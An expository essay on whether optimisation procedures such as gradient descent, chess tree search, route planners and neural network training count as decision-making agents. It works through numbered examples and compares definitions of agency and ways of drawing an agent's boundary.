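# Whether optimisation procedures that act on internal representations are decision-making agents

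## The question and four example procedures

An optimisation procedure is a process that searches for options that score well on an objective. One example is gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested in 1847. It changes one number, or a great many at once, in small steps, each in the direction that improves the score. Another example is the search inside a chess program, which runs through possible continuations of the game and returns the move with the best prospects. Both procedures select among options by working on data in a computer's memory, such as an estimate or a tree of positions. People who study agency disagree about whether this makes the procedures agents in the same sense as a person or a robot.

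Suppose a procedure settles on the best of many options, and the only thing it directly changes is its own data. Has anything made a decision? If so, does it matter that the decision's direct effects stayed inside the machine?

The answer matters for AI safety, the field that studies the harm advanced AI systems might do, because a system that pursues goals in the world looks more dangerous than one that only calculates. The word "optimizer" is ordinarily used for both. In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Joar Skalse separates a system that solves a computational optimisation problem from a system that optimises its environment, and gives an example of each without the other. A program that solves linear programs (problems of maximising a weighted sum within linear limits) is an optimiser in the computational sense. If its output were connected to some environment, there would be no reason to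 expect it to push that environment in any particular direction unless the connection were especially clever. A simple learning system that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation will come to push its environment in a definite direction, although Skalse finds no optimisation algorithm running inside it.

### The basic terms

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint describes an optimisation problem as having two parts. The objective function gives each option a score to maximise or minimise. The feasible region, or search space, is the set of options, such as all real numbers or all routes from the station to the airport.

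A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next. Hanna and Corrado (2025) write it as π: S → Δ(A) in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, where S is the set of states the environment can be in, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. A policy can therefore always choose the same action in a given state, or choose among several at random with set probabilities. It need not involve search, since a programmer could write it in advance as a long table.

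A world model is a representation that a system uses to predict what would follow from its options. Chess programs need one to work out what the board would look like after a possible move.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), a framework for programs built around a large language model, distinguishes internal from external actions by what they act on. External actions interact with an environment, for instance by controlling a robot or navigating a website. Internal actions interact with the program's own memory. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning updates short-term working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. The distinction also applies to systems without a language model. An internal action is a choice whose direct effect is on the system's own data or computation, and an external action is one whose direct effect is on something outside the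 system's boundary. An analyst draws that boundary between the system and its environment.

Both definitions depend heavily on the word "direct", since a number in memory may later be used to steer a car. "Action" is only a label for now, because whether changing a stored number counts as an action is part of the dispute.

### Gradient descent: the square root of two

Flint's essay has a conveniently small example. A computer can find the square root of two by minimising

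f(x) = (x² − 2)²

which is zero when x² is exactly 2 and positive otherwise. The objective function is f, the search space is the real number line, and the data that the procedure works on is a single number, the current estimate x.

At each step the computer calculates the gradient, which is the slope of f at the current estimate and here equals 4x(x² − 2). It then subtracts the gradient times a fixed step size from the estimate. This moves the estimate in the direction in which f falls, which is up when the gradient is negative and down when it is positive. If the estimate starts at 1.0 and the step size is 0.05, the first gradient is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2) = −4, and the estimate moves up by 0.2.

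| Estimate x | Score f(x) | Gradient | Change to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.0000 | −4.000 | +0.200 |
| 1.200 | 0.3136 | −2.688 | +0.134 |
| 1.334 | 0.0481 | −1.171 | +0.059 |
| 1.393 | 0.0036 | −0.333 | +0.017 |
| 1.410 | 0.0002 | −0.074 | +0.004 |

The true value is 1.41421…, and by this stage each step removes about four fifths of the remaining error. Flint's own code uses a much smaller step size, 0.001, and stops once the gradient's magnitude is below 10⁻⁸. It takes more than a thousand steps to reach the same value.

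The programmer fixes the step size, and a bad choice makes the run fail. With a step size of 0.25, the estimates go 1.0, 2.0, −2.0, 2.0, −2.0 and keep alternating forever. The starting point also matters, so Flint's claim that it can be any number is slightly too broad. Starting at −1.0 leads to the negative square root of two, and starting at exactly zero stops the loop at once with a wrong answer, because the slope there is zero.

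The loop never lays two candidates side by side. Each pass computes one slope and makes one change. Flint's code does calculate the score f(x) on every pass, but then makes no use of it, because only the slope enters the update. So if gradient descent "chooses among options", it does so in a thinner sense than a chess program does. (Flint's own interest is in what happens when somebody overwrites the estimate in the middle of a run, which bears on whether the procedure controls anything.)

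### A chess program: tree search

A classical chess program builds a game tree in memory. The current position is at the top, with a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on down to some depth. A scoring rule gives each position at the bottom a number, which is high if the position is good for the program. The minimax rule then works back up the tree, giving each position the highest value among those directly below it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

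Take a tree with only two moves. Move A allows replies that lead to positions worth 3 and 5. Move B allows replies that lead to positions worth 2 and 9. Then:

- A is worth min(3, 5) = 3
- B is worth min(2, 9) = 2

The larger of these is 3, so the program plays A. The 9 is the highest value in the tree, but it doesn't affect the choice because the opponent will pick the lower value. The program can even skip computing the 9. Once it has found that A guarantees a 3, a single reply worth 2 is enough to rule out B. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning.

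The result depends on the assumption about the opponent. Against someone who replied at random, A would be worth 4 on average and B 5.5, so B would be the better move. The program's world model therefore consists of the rules of chess, which are exact, and a guess about the other player, which may be wrong.

In a real game the full tree is far too big to build. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, notes that the true quality of a move takes far too much computation to evaluate directly, so programs search recursively through smaller subgames and mix in approximations. These can be heuristic evaluations of the board or "rollouts", in which the program plays a line out quickly to see how it ends. All of this happens in memory, so the board stays the same when a program examines a queen sacrifice and rejects it. A piece moves on the board only when the program plays A, and that is an external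 action if the board lies outside the boundary.

### A route planner

Holden Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example when he argued for "tool AI", meaning systems that compute and display answers but leave people to act on them. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. As Karnofsky describes it, the software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best-scoring one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

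Suppose the score is expected travel time. The motorway takes 22 minutes plus an expected 15 in a jam, for a total of 37, and a back road takes 31, so the planner shows the back road. Comparing two routes is easy, but a city has too many to list. A textbook planner therefore works outwards from the starting point, junction by junction. It stores the quickest route found so far to each junction, always extends the quickest of these first, and stops when no quicker route to the destination is possible.

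A route planner's search space is the set of routes, and its world model is the map together with its traffic estimates. Unlike the rules of chess, the map can be out of date. The planner finishes by displaying a route on a screen, and someone else does the driving.

### The training run of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, build a very small one, with 23 weights and biases, to sort ten points on a map into two categories, which could represent successful and unsuccessful oil drilling sites. The network takes in a point's two coordinates and gives out two numbers, which should be close to (1, 0) for a point in category A and (0, 1) for a point in category B. The objective function, which they call the cost, is half the squared distance between output and target, averaged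 over the ten points.

The ten points stay fixed during training, and only the weights and biases change. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), a tutorial, illustrates this with a "cartoon" network of 42 weights and 10 biases. The error is a function of all 52. Training means looking for values that make the error small, so the search space is the set of all possible settings of the weights and biases.

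The update rule is the one from the square-root example, applied to many numbers at once:

p → p − η∇Cost(p)

Here p is the list of all the weights and biases, ∇Cost(p) is the gradient, which lists the slope of the cost for each of them, and η is the step size, usually called the "learning rate". For a small step, the change in cost is approximately the gradient multiplied by the step. The minus sign points the step directly against the gradient, which makes that product more negative than any other step of the same length would. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all the slopes efficiently.

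In large training runs, computing the slopes over all the training data at every step would take too long, so the computer uses one randomly drawn example or a small random batch. Such a step can increase the overall error, which is why Higham and Higham drop the last word from the usual name, "stochastic gradient descent". The procedure is also not guaranteed to find the best setting. Exhaustive search is already impractical with 23 numbers, and the off-the-shelf solver they used on the ten points did not always find an acceptable answer.

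The training run, which is the optimisation procedure, is distinct from the trained network it produces. The run directly changes the weights, whereas the trained network in the drilling example sorts new points without any further optimising. In *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists*, de Miranda, de Lima and Farias (2025) describe training as essentially an iterative update of the weights. They also note that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards, the model is usually called an "agent". The trained network there serves as a policy. This usage leaves open whether the process that adjusted the network's weights is also an agent.

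### The thermostat, for comparison

A thermostat reads a room's temperature from a sensor, compares it with a target, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is warm enough. Demski describes it as a negative feedback loop with a sensor, an actuator (a part that changes something physical, here the heating switch) and a policy of correcting the temperature when the reading differs from the target.

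The thermostat is a useful comparison because it is close to the reverse of the other four. It does no search and has no world model to predict the effect of its switch, but it changes the temperature of a room, which lies outside the device on the most natural way of drawing the boundary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the thermostat, alongside a rock rolling down a hill, as a puzzle case for agency, and writers on the subject still use it. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a page of notes on Issa Rice's wiki, lists it among cases for checking definitions, together with a chess algorithm that only does tree search, a bottle cap, a plant and natural selection.

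### Three answers

Some people hold that optimisation procedures are agents, because having a goal just means reliably steering towards a result. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes this argument about chess programs and checkmate. Others hold that they are not agents, because finding the best-scoring option is only a calculation, while an agent also acts on the result. Karnofsky distinguishes Google Maps from an agent in this way. A third view is that the answer depends on how one describes the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices about where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as pursuing a goal and what counts as adapting.

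## What counts as an agent, and where an agent ends

Definitions of an agent differ mostly in how much they require to happen inside the system. Some require only inputs and outputs, and gradient descent meets those easily. Others require deliberation about alternatives, or a body that maintains itself, and gradient descent has neither. Nearly all assume that someone has already decided where the system ends and its environment begins, which is an open question for software.

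### Percepts and actions

A standard definition in computer science comes from the AI textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995. An agent, in their sense, is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (parts that produce an effect, such as motors). In the same year Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A percept is whatever the system takes in at one instant. An agent function f turns the history of percepts into an action, and the environment has a state that the action changes:

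- action(t) = f(percepts up to t)
- state(t+1) = fₑ(action(t), state(t))
- percept(t) = fₚ(state(t))

The definition deliberately does not specify the entity's inner workings. The entity's actions are what matter at first, and it does not need to think at all.

The square-root loop fits these equations easily if the stored estimate counts as its environment. The state is 1.0, the percept is a slope of −4, the action is +0.2, and the next state is 1.2. But almost everything else fits them too. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if receiving input is sensing and producing output is acting, every program is an agent. This isn't a problem for Russell and Norvig, who, in a remark that Franklin and Graesser quote, describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

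Russell and Subramanian treat a chess program's growing of the game tree as a series of computations that lead up to an external action. While an agent is still thinking, its agent function can return a "null action". So a program that examines ten million positions and then moves a knight has taken only one external action, the knight move. This description depends on choosing the board as the environment. The same equations would describe the search code with the tree as its environment, and adding a position to the tree would then be an action. Russell and Subramanian reserve the word "action" for what an agent does in the external world, but the equations don't specify which world is external.

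They also distinguish an agent's program from its architecture, the machinery that runs the program and connects it to the environment. A physical agent needs both, so strictly speaking, the candidate is a computer running gradient descent, not the rule on paper.

### Acting over time

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that excluded ordinary programs. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The agent pursues its own agenda, which may come from a designer, and its actions affect what it senses later.

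A payroll program is not an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because its output does not normally change its later input and it runs once, then waits for someone to call it again. A spell checker that runs on request is excluded for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. A subroutine of an agent need not itself be an agent. A thermostat does qualify, which Franklin and Graesser accept as one of the strange results at the extremes of a definition.

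The route planner seems to fail the test, as the payroll program does, because it answers a request and stops. The chess program passes the test while it is playing a game, because each move affects the position it faces next. It fails the test if a user gives it a single position and asks for the best move, even though its search in memory may be identical.

Gradient descent is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as its environment. If the environment is the user and the screen, the square-root program is like the payroll program, since it runs, prints 1.414 and stops. If the environment is the memory cell that holds x, each step changes the slope at the next step, for a thousand steps or more. Franklin and Graesser don't rule out such environments in principle, because they accept "artificial life" agents that exist only in a computer's memory. But they claim that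 most ordinary programs fail to be agents however the environment is defined. That claim is convincing for a payroll program but much less so for a loop whose output is its own next input.

Franklin and Graesser's "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" states that a system is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

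### Goals as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction. As Abel and colleagues summarise his view, people can explain a system at three levels: its physical properties (the physical stance), what it is built to do (the design stance), and its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Roughly, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the most useful way to understand it.

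This separates the chess program from the square-root loop quite well. Someone who assumes that the program "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without reading any code. To get the same prediction from the design, they would have to carry out the search. The square-root loop has a one-line design that anyone can run by hand, so talk of wanting adds nothing and can even mislead. At a step size of 0.25, the loop jumps endlessly between 2 and −2, which follows from its design but would be odd behaviour for something that wanted the square root of two.

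In a large training run, though, nobody can work out billions of weight changes by hand, and "it will find weights that make the error small" is about the best short prediction available. So the same update rule can look like mere arithmetic when it adjusts one number and like goal pursuit when it adjusts billions. Dennett's standard gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, but that reason depends on how hard the system is to predict, not on whether its actions are internal.

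### Deliberation and reasons

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers of action have usually taken human intentional action as the paradigm case, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. If acting means acting for reasons, with beliefs about the situation and a desire for some outcome, then a thermostat clearly lacks what acting requires, but it is hard to say what kind of agency a bacterium might have.

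Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, cite several accounts in this tradition. Harry Frankfurt emphasised reflection on one's own motives, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, and Robert Kane the weighing of alternatives. Adlam and colleagues draw on these accounts and on decision theory for three conditions that we can check in a machine. An agent must be able to build a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

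Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8. Getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise +5, so walking in the rain comes to −5 and walking in the dry to +5. The expected utility of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the bus is the better choice if it scores higher than that. To make such a comparison, the agent copies its model of the world once for each option and simulates that option in the copy. (The copying matters to their main argument, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.)

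Tree search almost fits that description. Minimax uses the worst case instead of an average, but a chess program still models outcomes, evaluates them and, in a real game, acts. Gradient descent doesn't fit, because it never compares two candidates.

The route planner models and evaluates routes but does not drive, so it fails only at the last step. Adlam and colleagues mention a robot taxi, borrowed from Russell and Norvig's classification of agents, that scores routes by time, cost and comfort and then takes the best one. The same scoring code could run in the taxi and in a phone, but this definition counts only the taxi as an agent, because it drives the route it selects.

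A philosopher who thinks agents need real beliefs will say the chess program has only numbers. Adlam and colleagues don't try to settle this question. Their conditions are about what the representations do.

### Degrees of agency

Recent writers on AI systems often don't treat agency as a yes-or-no question. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, note that the conditions for agency in AI are much looser than those for people, and propose "functional agency", which comes in degrees. A system with functional agency generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and changes its behaviour when that relation changes. It needs autonomy over how it pursues the objective, but someone else may set the objective.

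Under this account of functional agency, systems differ in how they model outcomes and how they adapt. A person can imagine what would have happened otherwise and can rethink a whole strategy. A large language model works with correlations between prompts and responses, and adapts to the conversation without changing its weights. A thermostat has no functional agency because it only reacts, with no outcome model and no adaptation.

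Gradient descent does better than the thermostat here because the slope is a small outcome model, which predicts how a change in x will affect the score. At x = 1.0 the slope is −4, so increasing x by 0.2 should lower the score by 0.8, and the score falls by 0.69. The prediction holds only nearby. With a step size of 0.25, the loop increases x by 1.0 and the slope predicts a fall of 4, but the score rises from 1 to 4. The loop therefore has a model of its options that is good for one short step, which is enough for a low grade on this scale but far less than Adlam and colleagues require.

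### From three conditions to four

All of these definitions rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", which themselves need explaining. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde made this complaint in *Defining Agency* (2009) and set three conditions for agency. The system must define itself as an individual, be an active source of its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction by a norm of its own.

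A few cases show how the conditions work:

- A gas has no identity apart from the container that holds it.
- A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is doing the work.
- A person with Parkinson's tremors supplies the energy for the movement, but the movement answers to no norm.
- A bacterium that swims towards food passes on all three.

Energy alone does not determine who is acting. A diver and a person who has slipped off a cliff fall in almost the same way, but the dive is an action because the diver jumped, which changed the conditions of the later interaction with the environment. The bacterium and gradient descent both follow a gradient, but the bacterium may starve if it goes the wrong way, while an optimisation loop loses nothing by settling on the wrong number. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the bacterium's norm in its need to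 keep itself going.

Abel and colleagues adapt this account into four conditions by splitting the last one. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Their more important change is to let an observer choose the boundary and the standards, and they argue that this choice is unavoidable. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require the system to produce its own boundary and norms. If an observer had to draw the boundary, something would have to make the observer an individual too, and if that took another observer, the explanation would never end. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on self-maintaining systems.

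### Why each condition needs a choice

An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. In Niels Bohr's example, a stick that a person is holding can belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can count the stored estimate in gradient descent as part of the loop or as the thing the loop works on. The same is true of a chess program's search tree.

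The **source of action** condition separates a bird flapping its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets it depends on which causal variables an analyst picks, drawing on a causal test for agents devised by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, studied a similar question by tracing the causes of simulated creatures' movements back through their networks. Each network had at most eight on/off nodes (two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes), and the creatures evolved over 30,000 generations to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In creatures with one sensor instead of two, hidden nodes made up a larger share of the direct causes. In creatures with two sensors and a harder task, the hidden causes were weaker than in the baseline group, so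 difficulty alone did not make actions more internally caused.

The method requires someone to say which nodes are sensors, and for the square-root loop the result depends on that choice. If the estimate is outside the boundary, a sensor reading causes every update. If the estimate is inside, there are no sensors, and each update is caused by earlier estimates, going back to the starting value that the programmer typed in. A chess program receives the opponent's moves from outside wherever the boundary is drawn, but it generates the search tree itself.

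A **goal** is hard to pin down from behaviour. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of 20 °C. The hypothesis that a system assigns zero value to every outcome fits any behaviour, because every action would then be equally good. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore need a further principle to pick a meaningful goal, such as a preference for simple explanations. For the chess program, the goals "win the game" and "reach positions that the scoring rule rates highly" predict the same moves until the scoring rule misjudges a position. For gradient descent, the goal is usually said to be a low score, but the update itself never uses the score.

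Whether a system shows **adaptation** depends on what counts as a change. A chess program is adaptive in the sense that it responds differently to different moves. But without randomness or time limits, it always gives the same answer to the same position, so one could equally call it a fixed rule. The square-root loop takes smaller steps as the slope flattens, but it uses the same formula throughout.

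This is a philosophical argument, and Abel and colleagues say that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They call these choices "arbitrary", but the argument doesn't fully support that word, because an analyst can have to make a choice without every option being equally good.

### A best policy that changes with the boundary

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) treats the boundary mathematically, starting with programs that learn to play video games. The game produces a detailed screen, a pre-processing step shrinks it, and a neural network uses the small picture to estimate the value of each action. The shrinking step can be counted as part of the environment or the agent. Many algorithms run identically either way, but "the value of the best action in this state" changes, because two slightly different screens may shrink to the same small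 picture.

Where we draw an agent's boundary can change even a mathematical guarantee about its reward. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one pays 1 and the other 0, only one action is available, and the program predicts 0.5 for both. If the boundary is drawn so that the agent can't distinguish the situations, a standard type of theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the agent can distinguish them, the theorem guarantees only −0.5. The actual average is 0.5 in both cases, because there is only one action to take.

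The optimal policy can change too. Tree search has to return to the current state to try another line, and in a simulated game the convenient way to do this is to copy the computer's memory. Jiang points out that the copy can include the random number generator, which makes chance events predictable. In the earlier chess example, move B (worth 2 or 9) was better on average than move A (worth 3 or 5) against an opponent who replied at random. A search that had also copied the opponent's random number generator would play B only when it was going to be worth 9, and would otherwise play A. The rules and scores are the same, but the best policy is different because more of the world is observable.

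Jiang gives an extreme case in an appendix, which goes as follows with some numbers filled in. A player opens left or right. The game then enters state A with probability 0.9 after left and 0.6 after right, and otherwise state B. The player earns 1 point for a last move that matches the state. A player who can see the state always earns the point, so both openings are equally good. A player who can't see it should always guess A, and left is then clearly better, at 0.9 against 0.6. So an expert who sees the state may open either way, and a learner who can't see it gets no help from copying the expert. (For this kind of boundary-dependence Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10, which in the May 2019 version is about whether data can verify a theoretical assumption.)

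The expected return of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, is the same wherever the boundary is drawn. "Open left, then guess A" has an average return of 0.9 under either description. Moving the boundary changes what would have been best, but not what the machine does or what happens as a result.

### One training run, three boundaries

Suppose an oil company chooses drilling sites using the network from Higham and Higham, which has 23 weights and biases and is trained on ten labelled points. During training, one instruction changes one weight from 0.50 to 0.48.

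| Boundary around | What comes in | The change of weight is | External action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update code | 23 slopes | an external action | changing the weights |
| The whole training program | ten labelled points | an internal action | handing over the trained network |
| The program and the staff who deploy it | surveys, results from wells | an internal action | deploying the network and drilling |

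If the agent is the update code alone, the weights are its environment. The code receives gradients, changes the weights, and then receives new gradients that depend on that change, so it meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition at every step. All of its actions are external.

If the agent is the whole program, the same change of weight is a step in the agent's own computation. The program reads ten points at the start and receives no input after that. Its only external action is to output 23 numbers at the end, much as the chess program outputs a move. It has less to adapt to than the update code did, even though it contains that code.

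If the agent includes the staff, the whole training run is internal and deployment is the external action. The goal is now to find oil rather than to get a small error on ten points, and the agent can respond to a dry well by collecting better data and training again. This system easily meets all four conditions. But the staff would meet them without any neural network, so we can learn very little about gradient descent from the system's agency. Looking at the whole system does show where the effects of training end up, which someone who looked only at the update code would miss.

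The computer executes the same instruction in all three cases, so one cannot infer anything about an action's risk from the label "internal" without first specifying the boundary.

### Whether frames make agency a matter of perspective

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency a property of perspective, not of the system. Agency could then not be an objective feature of anything.

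Part of this objection is easy to answer. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. Likewise, anyone who draws the boundary around the whole training program has to agree that it does nothing external until it outputs its weights.

Physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They suggest, following Dennett, that one might choose frames by their power to predict or explain, but they leave comparing such principles to future work.

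Prediction rules out some frames. "The rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill" predicts nothing that gravity doesn't. We can test whether the thermostat that always gives 20 °C has the goal of matching its dial by turning the dial to 22. If it has that goal, the room will warm up, and if it is stuck, the temperature won't change. A claim about a goal can therefore be false, so it is more than a matter of perspective.

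Predictive success doesn't always single out one frame, though. Drawing the boundary around the update code works best for predicting the next weight in the drilling network, but predicting which piece of land will be drilled requires including the company. The most useful frame also depends on who is asking, since someone who could run the chess program's code instantly would not need to describe the program as wanting anything. Part of the objection therefore stands, because prediction can show that a frame is bad without showing that any frame is the right one.

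Kagan and colleagues would prefer to look inside the system. They sort information processing into three classes. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems transform their inputs by a fixed rule, and Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity. Only Class III systems can have agency, though being in that class is not enough.

This test also needs a frame, because the classification depends on where one draws the boundary. The update code always applies the same formula, so it falls short of Class III. The whole training program looks like Class III, because it contains a network that changes how it turns inputs into outputs at every step. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when systems sit inside other systems. They also classify similar thermostats differently, listing classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang"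 thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. Their own equations seem to put both in Class II, because one can recover the input of a Class I system from its output, apart from noise, but cannot recover a temperature from the fact that the heating is on.

Barandiaran and colleagues offer a more thorough solution. Their first condition for agency is that a system must define its own boundaries, which would make agency objective. But by this standard, people call robots agents only because the robots hold together mechanically or do something useful for an observer, and every example procedure fails the condition.

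### Where current AI systems have their boundary

The same choice comes up with AI agents based on large language models. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into a learned model, which produces text, and the runtime, an engineered program around the model. The runtime writes the prompts, stores the memory, decides when to stop or retry, and enforces permissions. If the model outputs a request for a web search, the runtime runs the search and puts the result into the next prompt. The interface between the model and the runtime is the "Cartesian cut", named after Descartes' division of mind and body, although the paper makes no claim about minds.

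Suppose the model produces a command to delete a file, and the runtime executes it. If the agent is the model alone, its only external action was to produce text, and the runtime deleted the file. If the agent includes both the model and the runtime, the command was an internal message and the deletion was the external action. The same choice of boundary arises in the training run, where the components pass gradients instead of text.

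There is some evidence that a boundary around the model and runtime together is better for predicting what such a product will do. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on how the runtime formats prompts, stores memory or handles errors, and a small repair to the runtime can greatly improve the system's ability. Someone who studied only the model would miss these effects. The cut between model and runtime is still useful to engineers, because they can record, restrict and block what passes through it.

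Engineers can also move control across the cut. The paper describes "bounded services", which plan or check while people keep the power to act, and "integrated agents", which learn to handle their own memory, timing and choice of actions. Today's tool-using agents fall between the two. The training method does not determine where a system falls, since even a model trained by reinforcement learning has a cut if an outside program still controls its memory, permissions and stopping.

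### Verdict on the examples

| | Percepts and actions (Russell and Norvig) | Feedback over time (Franklin and Graesser) | Models, compares and acts (Adlam and colleagues) | Own boundary and norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root loop | yes | if the estimate is its environment | no | no |
| Training run | yes | if the weights are its environment | no | no |
| Chess program | yes | during a game | during a game | no |
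| Route planner | yes | no | no, as it doesn't drive | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | no | no |

The chess program has the strongest claim to agency among the four optimisation procedures, but only while someone lets it play. Gradient descent can count as an agent in the weaker sense of acting on something and responding to the result, if its own data count as the thing it acts on. But it doesn't compare alternatives, wherever we draw its boundary, so it is not an agent under the definition closest to ordinary decision-making.

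## Treating updates and computations as actions

Computer scientists often write an optimisation procedure as a decision problem in which the procedure's own steps are the actions. In this form, gradient descent has a policy for changing its estimate, and a chess program chooses which positions to examine before it chooses a move. The mathematics is the same as for a robot crossing a room, but one can write almost any process this way, so the shared mathematics doesn't show that these procedures make decisions as a robot might. The form does help to identify a smaller group of procedures, which compare their possible next steps by how useful each would be.

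### Gradient descent as a policy

The usual mathematical form for such problems is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a cost or reward. Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, fit optimisation algorithms into it as follows:

- The state is the current estimate, together with the scores and gradients at this estimate and earlier ones.
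- The action is the step, meaning the amount to add to the estimate.
- The cost of a state is the value of the objective function there.

A policy takes in this record and returns the next step. For gradient descent the policy is

π = −γ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) is the gradient at the current estimate and γ is the step size. Other classical methods are simply other policies. Gradient descent with momentum, for example, adds up past gradients and gives less weight to older ones.

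The costs add up over a run, so a policy that reaches the minimum slowly does worse than one that gets there quickly, even if both end in the same place. These are the first five estimates of the square root of two under three step sizes:

| Step size | Estimates | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.000, 1.200, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 | 1.37 |
| 0.10 | 1.000, 1.400, 1.422, 1.409, 1.417 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1, 2, −2, 2, −2 | 17 |

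A step size of 0.10 gives the best of these policies, but this can't be determined within the loop. The loop applies whatever step size the programmer set, so someone has to compare the totals from outside it.

Li and Malik automated that comparison. They replaced the formula with a small neural network that receives the gradients and changes in score from the last 25 steps and outputs the next step. The network started as an imitation of gradient descent with momentum, and a reinforcement learning method then adjusted it to lower the total cost. In the first experiment, they trained the network on 90 small classification problems, each with 100 random points to sort into two groups, and tested it on 100 new problems.

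The learned rule beat gradient descent, with and without momentum, at almost every step, and it was especially fast early on. L-BFGS, a classical method that does very well on smooth, bowl-shaped problems like these, ended at slightly better values. (L-BFGS and another classical method failed to settle on 6% of the test problems. Li and Malik left those problems out of the averages, which flatters the two classical methods.)

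After training, the network does the same job the formula did. It reads the record and outputs a step without trying out several first. The comparison between good and bad policies happened during training.

### Choices at every level of a neural network

The size of a step is only one of the things that a program could choose about its own working. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern sorts such choices into levels, as part of an argument that agents will outcompete tools:

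- Within a computation, a network can choose which parts of its input to work on, what to fetch from memory, and how long to continue before answering.
- In training, it can choose which examples to use for the next update and how far to move each weight.
- In data selection, it can choose which new examples to ask for.
- In network design, it can choose the number of layers, the kinds of units, and settings such as the learning rate.

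Beyond these are actions in an outside environment, such as running an experiment.

A program that chooses its own data can learn from far fewer examples. Suppose it has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and a person will tell it whether any given point lies above or below. If the program always asks about the middle of the remaining interval, ten answers locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. With points picked at random, the same precision takes on the order of a thousand answers. The program only picks numbers, but a person has to answer, so choosing data is already at the edge of what one could call internal. Picking an example from a stored dataset happens inside the machine, but asking someone to label a new photograph does not.

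Gwern's list counts rather different things as actions. One is attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. A standard attention layer computes those weights from the input in a single pass, without estimating what would happen if it weighted the input differently. Another is a program's request for data, which may well involve estimating how much the program would learn from each candidate and comparing those estimates to choose the best one.

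The square-root loop makes none of these choices, because the programmer fixes the step size and the slope fixes the direction. An ordinary training run selects a batch of examples for each step, but at random.

### The price of a computation

Rational metareasoning, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed around 1990, is a theory of how to choose what to think about. It treats each computation as an action that uses resources. In 1968, J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good had already independently proposed choosing computations by how much they should improve the final decision, and Good had chess in mind.

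Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) give a simple version in *Selecting Computations*. The state is the list of results so far. The program can either run another computation or stop and make the move that now has the highest expected value. Its total reward is the value of that move minus a fixed amount c for each computation. In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the states are the program's beliefs. Computations have no effect on the outside world, so each one lowers the reward and can make up for this only by leading to a better move.

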